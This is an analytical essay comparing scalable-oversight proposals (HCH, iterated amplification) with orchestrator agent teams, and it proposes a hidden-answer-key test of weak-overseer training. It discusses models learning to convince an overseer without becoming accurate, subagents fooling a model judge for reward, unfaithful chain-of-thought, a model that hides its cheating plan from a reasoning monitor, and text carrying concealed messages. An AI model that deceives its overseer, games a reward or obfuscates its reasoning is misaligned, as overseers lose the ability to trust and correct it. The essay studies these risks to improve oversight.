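*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates low success rates for chains of weaker overseers, which suggests that judging without an answer key is hard. But it extrapolates those estimates from games between models, and it didn't train any model on the overseers' verdicts.

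### A test with a hidden answer key

Each of these experiments covers part of the supervision claim, but none has a weak overseer that gets help from a strong model and then trains that model using only the overseer's judgements.

| Experiment | Who splits the task | What learns | What decides that an answer is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A hand-coded program | The worker, from scratch | The program's way of combining answers |
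| *Kimi K2.5* | The orchestrator | The orchestrator | Checkable results, with model graders in addition |
| Nie and colleagues | A weak model | The weak model | Accuracy on problems with known answers |
| Burns and colleagues | Nobody | A strong model | A weak model's labels |
| Hidden-key test | A weak model | A strong model | The weak model's judgement, with the strong model's help |

The test in the last row is feasible with open models. Call the weak model W and the strong one S.

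1. Collect several thousand new problems that W can't solve, even in 100 attempts, and lock the answers away.
2. Let W split each problem, give the parts to copies of S, and combine or judge what they return.
3. Train S on the outcome, and repeat this for a number of rounds fixed in advance.
4. Open the key and score every version of S, along with every verdict that W gave.

The problems have to be new because S may have memorized published ones. W also has to find its own way to split them. The October 2026 study that taught a restricted model to split tasks used examples from much stronger models, and a human overseer of the strongest model wouldn't have that help.

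Some version of step 3 should reward S for W's approval, since a model trained only to imitate isn't rewarded for exploiting W's mistakes. Comparing W's approval rate with S's accuracy then shows what S learned. Suppose W approves 70% of the answers in the first round and 95% in the last. If accuracy has risen from 60% to 85%, the training worked. If it is still 60%, S has learned to convince W without becoming more accurate. With 1,000 problems in the final test, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish these outcomes.

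The experiment needs three other versions of S for comparison. The first is trained on the correct answers, to show how well S could have done. The second is trained on labels that W produced without help, as in the design by Burns and colleagues, to show whether the team added anything. The third gets no further training, to show what S could already do. If S answered 60% of the problems correctly from the start and 62% after many rounds, the overseer would have contributed little, even if W itself scored far lower.

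A failure with one pair of models might only mean that the gap in ability was too wide, so the researcher would repeat the test with stronger and weaker versions of W. Instructing some copies of S to mislead W would also help, because cooperative copies can't show how W would cope with a model with its own aims.

Scoring S against an answer key can't show whether it has adopted W's goal, but a small addition to the experiment could. The researcher tells only W that an hour of a passenger's time is worth €25, and W compares transit designs with S's help without telling S the figure. S then chooses between new designs by itself. If it prefers the faster design to the cheaper one until each passenger hour saved costs more than about €25, it has learned the value from W's choices. If its cost forecasts have improved but its limit is still €15, as it was before training, W has made it more skilled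 without changing its goal.

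## Which arguments from one design to the other fail?

Until someone runs a test like that, people have to argue from existing systems, and it's easy to mistake a result about one design for a result about the other. Five such arguments fail, though each supports a weaker conclusion. The inferences that hold are mostly about the overhead of delegation and how instructions go wrong.

### Capable teams and aligned teams

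1. Orchestrators solve tasks that one instance of the same model can't.
2. An orchestrator with subagents is an amplification step.
3. A step that makes a system more capable also keeps its aims intact.
4. So repeated amplification can produce aligned systems far more capable than people.

Step 3 assumes the preservation claim, and solved tasks are not evidence for it. For example, in Shen and colleagues' study, teams of agents wrote better business plans than single agents but followed the model's ethical guidelines less closely.

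The training method in Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, makes the gap easy to see. They train one model to start copies of itself, which may start further copies, and every instance in the tree earns a reward by the same rule:

reward = own success + λ × average success of its direct subagents

With λ = 0.4, an instance that solves its task using four subagents, three of which succeed, gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. In a crafting game, a program can check whether each subagent succeeded. On long documents, no such check exists for the subtasks, so another language model judges the subagents' work. A subagent that fooled this judge would get as much reward as an honest one. High scores after such training show that the model has learned to delegate, but not what it would do when deception would increase its reward.

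Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) comes close to making the argument. It describes agents based on written reasoning and decomposition as the most plausible route for "bootstrapping subhuman systems into trusted superhuman systems", and adds that this route looks more plausible over time. But Christiano calls the systems "trusted" because people can follow the steps, not because the agents perform well.

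A modest conclusion survives, which is that decomposition experiments can give preliminary evidence that factored cognition is viable in real models. Researchers writing on EleutherAI's blog hoped only for this when they used decomposition on toy arithmetic tasks that GPT-3, a model from 2020, couldn't otherwise do. Success of this kind does make the whole plan more likely to work. If someone gives amplification a 50% chance of making systems capable enough and, if it does, a 30% chance of keeping them aligned, the plan has a 15% chance of working. If the record of orchestrators raises the 50% to 90%, the plan's chance rises to 27%, but no further success of the same kind can raise it above 30%.

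### Does losing to a single agent count against HCH?

1. With equal budgets, a single model instance often does as well as a team or better.
2. If splitting the work doesn't help a strong model, it won't help a person with 15 minutes.
3. HCH gets its ability from splitting questions among such people.
4. So HCH would be little better than one such person.

Step 2 is false. A current model answering a question about a 60,000-word report can read the whole report, which is about 80,000 tokens, so handing the chapters to subagents mainly adds summaries that may leave something out. Hugh reads about 3,750 words in 15 minutes. Reading the report once takes 16 Hughs, so he can't answer the question without splitting it.

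The budgets differ too. An equal-budget test of Ought's two-step tree would compare 10,101 Hughs working for 15 minutes each with one Hugh working for about 2,500 hours. HCH doesn't have to outperform the single Hugh, because it is meant for cases where nobody can spend 2,500 hours.

One forum contributor raised a similar possibility, noting that AI companies have improved their models mainly through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, not through iterated amplification. The contributor asked whether this reveals a flaw in language models, in human reasoning (so that HCH was never going to work), or in reasoning itself. One reply gave a better reason for pessimism about HCH, which doesn't depend on orchestrators: thinking can't make up for missing evidence, and it's often much easier to go and look than to work something out.

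The equal-budget results do support the weaker conclusion that splitting a task has drawbacks, and Hugh faces them too. Ought allows him 100 delegations, but if he used them all, he would have nine seconds to write each question and read its answer. Nine seconds each is enough when he asks 70 nearly identical questions about boards of directors. If every question needs two minutes of thought and every answer one minute of reading, he can ask only five. Teams of models did worst on plans in which each step depends on earlier ones. Hugh should expect trouble with such plans too, but nobody can tell how much from the models' scores.

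### Relays of people and teams of models

1. Volunteers who passed mathematical problems along in ten-minute turns solved few of them.
2. Teams of models also divide work among members who each do a small part.
3. Whatever defeated the volunteers will defeat the models.
4. So teams of models will fail at hard problems.

Wentworth comes closest to making this argument. He cites the relay and the experience of companies as evidence that people are bad at dividing problems, and thinks that proposals such as HCH would inherit this weakness. His reason for step 3 is that the AI systems in those proposals imitate people. The argument deserves an answer when applied to HCH, but it is much weaker when applied to orchestrators, because their workers differ from the volunteers in several important ways.

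Arguments based on how long the human volunteers took to read don't carry over to model copies. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes, or two whole turns of the relay, to read a ten-page document of 5,000 words. A model instance reads it in seconds. The handover that used up many of the volunteers' turns therefore takes a model very little time, although the model may still misunderstand what it reads.

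Models also usually have the advantage in patience. An instance will check the thousandth line of a list as readily as the first, and Meyerson and colleagues' workers made a million dull moves without a mistake. But more persistence isn't always better, as Anthropic found when some early agents kept searching the web endlessly for sources that didn't exist.

Shared training is probably the most important difference. The volunteers were strangers with their own habits, and most had little practice at relay. One participant in the discussion with Wentworth pointed out that teaching a team of people a good procedure takes effort for each new member, while a developer who trains one model has trained every copy of it. Wentworth agreed, but said that if so much depends on shared training, it should be more central to the proposals and researchers should test it on people soon. Developers have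 started to do the equivalent with models. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) predicted that teams held together by elaborate prompts wouldn't last. Both Gandhi and colleagues' method and Moonshot's now reward a model for delegating well.

The same participant also argued that if each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 perfect rounds of amplification would approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth answered that organisations tend to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend any idea by supposing that things change at some enormous size. He is right that size alone is no reason for hope, because a large tree helps only if somebody can say what the extra agents would do, such as checking every claim twice.

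This participant had predicted the relay's poor results. Before anyone played, he estimated that one of the problems would take the group more than 50 times as long as it would take him, or over 250 hours of work spread across 1,500 players. He thought an easier problem, one that takes a person 45 minutes, was much more doable, and he said later that he would have been significantly more optimistic with 30-minute turns. On this view, the relay shows what happens when turns are too short, relative to the problem, for players to explain anything. The same ratio should matter for models. An instance whose context window holds a tenth of what a task requires may fail in the same way as the players who couldn't find the wrong line of code. The relay is therefore a good reason to look for lost understanding at every handover, but it doesn't predict the result.

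### Readable messages

1. A tree of people is trustworthy because trusted people do the thinking, in steps that others can read.
2. Model instances also write out their steps and send one another readable messages.
3. The steps that a model writes are the steps by which it reaches its answer.
4. So a tree of models is trustworthy for the same reason.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend something close to the conclusion in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, without mentioning HCH. A language agent, as they use the term, is a system that repeatedly calls a language model for different mental tasks. Its goals are written in ordinary language that people can read, and they argue that this design makes its behaviour predictable.

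In 2023, Christiano and Habryka disagreed mainly about step 3. Christiano thought AI was heading towards systems that "imitate human cognitive steps and then compose them into impressive performance". If that is right, even an astonishing result consists of small steps that a person could follow. As evidence, he pointed out that models do much better when they reason in sentences before answering, which he believed they had learned almost entirely by copying people who reason in writing.

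Habryka thought this described the models poorly. They remember far more than any person, and he saw no human-like steps in that. When he programmed with Codex, it mostly produced the solution in one go, faster than he could have typed it and in a way that seemed alien to him. He also expected written reasoning to become less faithful as the models improved. Christiano replied that people know and wrote down almost all the facts the models use, so the models' memory isn't evidence for either side.

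They disagreed less about faithfulness than this suggests. Christiano also expected written reasoning to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, because a better model can answer them without the steps. The hardest questions a model can answer are the ones that matter. A later commenter argued that current models can't reliably chain even two facts together without writing, so they have to write out their reasoning on hard questions. Habryka disagreed, saying that a model forced to begin its answer immediately still gets almost all questions right, so only the most difficult ones require visible reasoning.

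Experiments in 2025 supported parts of both positions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Step 3 was therefore false most of the time, at least for these two models, which are now old, and for questions they could answer without writing down the information they were using.

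In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied longer programming tasks. A weaker model could often catch a stronger one cheating by reading its written reasoning, which worked far better than watching only its actions. But when the researchers strongly penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the model learned to leave out the plan and kept cheating. So whether a model's written reasoning matches its actual reasoning depends partly on how hard the task is and partly on what the training rewarded.

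Messages between instances are a somewhat better case than private notes, because a subagent with a fresh context window knows about its task only what the message and its tools provide. If the lead writes, "Compare these suppliers, but leave out Acme", a reader can tell why Acme is missing from the subagent's report, but not why the lead wanted it left out. Habryka also warned that models can learn to hide information in innocent-looking text if training pushes them that way. In Gandhi and colleagues' method, a subagent may return any kind of data its parent asks for, and the reward depends on success, so it gives the model no reason to keep its messages clear to people.

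Even perfectly faithful messages wouldn't make a team trustworthy. People trust HCH, to the extent that they do, because Hugh does the thinking. If the model copies in a team had bad aims, an honest record of their work would be a good reason not to trust them.

A supervisor who has time to read the messages can, however, check them for lost requirements. The argument above also omits a condition in Christiano's proposal. He wanted developers to distil the team's work back into the model by rewarding steps that a reviewer approves of, not just good outcomes. He considered this about as safe as pure imitation and much more likely to keep up with other methods. In his view, readable steps are safer if the developer keeps training on them.

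### Christiano's ceiling

1. Buildable versions of HCH can't be more capable than the predictor they use.
2. A team of model instances is a buildable version of HCH, with the model as its predictor.
3. So a team can't be more capable than its model.

Nobody seems to have published this argument, but a reader of paulfchristiano's original post could easily draw it. Step 1 is his, and it is true of the systems he had in mind. One uses the prediction algorithm described earlier, here called P. Another uses a reinforcement learner, which looks for the answer that a human would rate highest after consulting the learner. A third uses a betting market on what the human will say. In the notation used earlier, the version with a predictor and an orchestrator look like this:

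- HCHᴾ(Q) = P(Q), where P has learned to predict H(Q; P)
- Amplify^M(M)(Q) = M(Q; M)

The first system answers with a single prediction. The human and the helpers appear only in what P tries to predict, and nobody runs them when a question arrives. Since the answer is P's output, it can't be better than P's output. An orchestrator really does run its model many times, so step 2 puts it in the wrong category. (Christiano didn't know whether his versions would even reach the ceiling. He guessed that the reinforcement learner probably could and that the other two probably couldn't.)

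Suppose a model can only pick the larger of two numbers. One call can't sort a list of 1,000 numbers, but a program using a standard sorting method can do it with fewer than 9,000 calls, made one after another.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves a far more general result. Its model has two special commands. "Call" pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only a subquestion. "Return" deletes the new context and adds just its answer to the old one. The contexts form a stack, and the model reads only the one on top. If S is the length of the longest context the model has to read, the model can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in about 2ˢ steps, give or take constant factors. With S = 40, that is about a trillion steps. A model that wrote all its work into one context would need a context about as long as the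 whole computation.

A single model can also save room by summarising its notes and deleting the originals. Yang and colleagues show that no method can do better within one context, and that a single level of calls is enough to match it. Deeper calls can do better if more problems can be solved in exponential time than with the corresponding amount of memory, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

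The theorem establishes what is possible for a model with suitable weights, not what training will produce. The tree may need an exponential number of levels, and the model may solve the same subquestion repeatedly. Even with recursion, everything a call has to read must fit into its context.

Still, trained models can also do more across several contexts than in one. Zhang and colleagues' recursive models answered questions about documents many times longer than their context windows. Gandhi and colleagues limited each instance of a 4-billion-parameter model to 8,000 tokens in a crafting game where most items require other items. They trained it on items with four to six layers of ingredients and tested it on items with seven to nine. They report that the trained agents solved tasks too large for one window, built trees up to ten levels deep and did well on tasks much harder than those in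 training. However, each recipe lists its ingredients, so the model hardly has to work out how to split a task.

Christiano's ceiling applies to the end product of iterated amplification, because distillation leaves one model that answers alone. That model can be much better than the one that began the training, but its ability is limited to what the learning method can fit into a single model. An orchestrator is limited too, because more calls can't supply a fact that isn't in the model, the tools or the question and can't be worked out from them.

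### Inferences that hold

Evidence about instructions in orchestrator systems also applies to amplification, because neither a subagent nor a copy of Hugh can recover what the sender left out of a message. Anthropic's subagents misread short instructions even though they and the lead agent came from the same family of models. Copies of Hugh may guess his meaning better because they think like him, but he shouldn't rely on that.

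In both designs, developers also have to worry about whether a worker asks for the right amount of help. Anthropic's early agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. The company fixed this with explicit rules: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. An unnecessary copy costs nothing in HCH, but in iterated amplification the developer pays for every call that goes into a training answer, so H or H′ needs similar rules. Token costs can therefore help developers estimate the price of training by amplification, but they aren't evidence about whether HCH would give good answers.

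Anthropic also reports that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how subagents behave. This is a good reason to retest a composite whenever its overseer changes. In iterated amplification, H′ keeps changing as it learns, so a test at the start of training doesn't show how the composite will behave at the end.

The theorem about recursion extends to people, because a patient person could follow its small steps. A deep enough tree of Hughs could run any program a computer can run in the same number of steps. Wentworth makes a similar point about people who each act as a single transistor in a giant computer, and calls such a tree entirely useless for alignment. The people could run an AI program that way, but its aims would come from the program, not from them. Both designs can therefore be powerful in principle without doing what anyone intended.

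A warning about HCH also applies to orchestrators that learn from their own work. In the comments on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to repeat it. A tree in which everyone gives that answer fits the definition of HCH. Christiano said he wouldn't count on a method to avoid such answers automatically.

Ordinary mistakes can sustain themselves in the same way. Suppose a model wrongly classifies a certain medicine as safe for children. Its subagents make the same mistake and confirm the classification, the orchestrator reports it, and the company trains the next model on the report. Every later team will then repeat the error. A single outside check, such as looking up the medicine's licence, would catch it. Where no such check exists, the developer has to search for answers whose only support is that earlier copies gave them.
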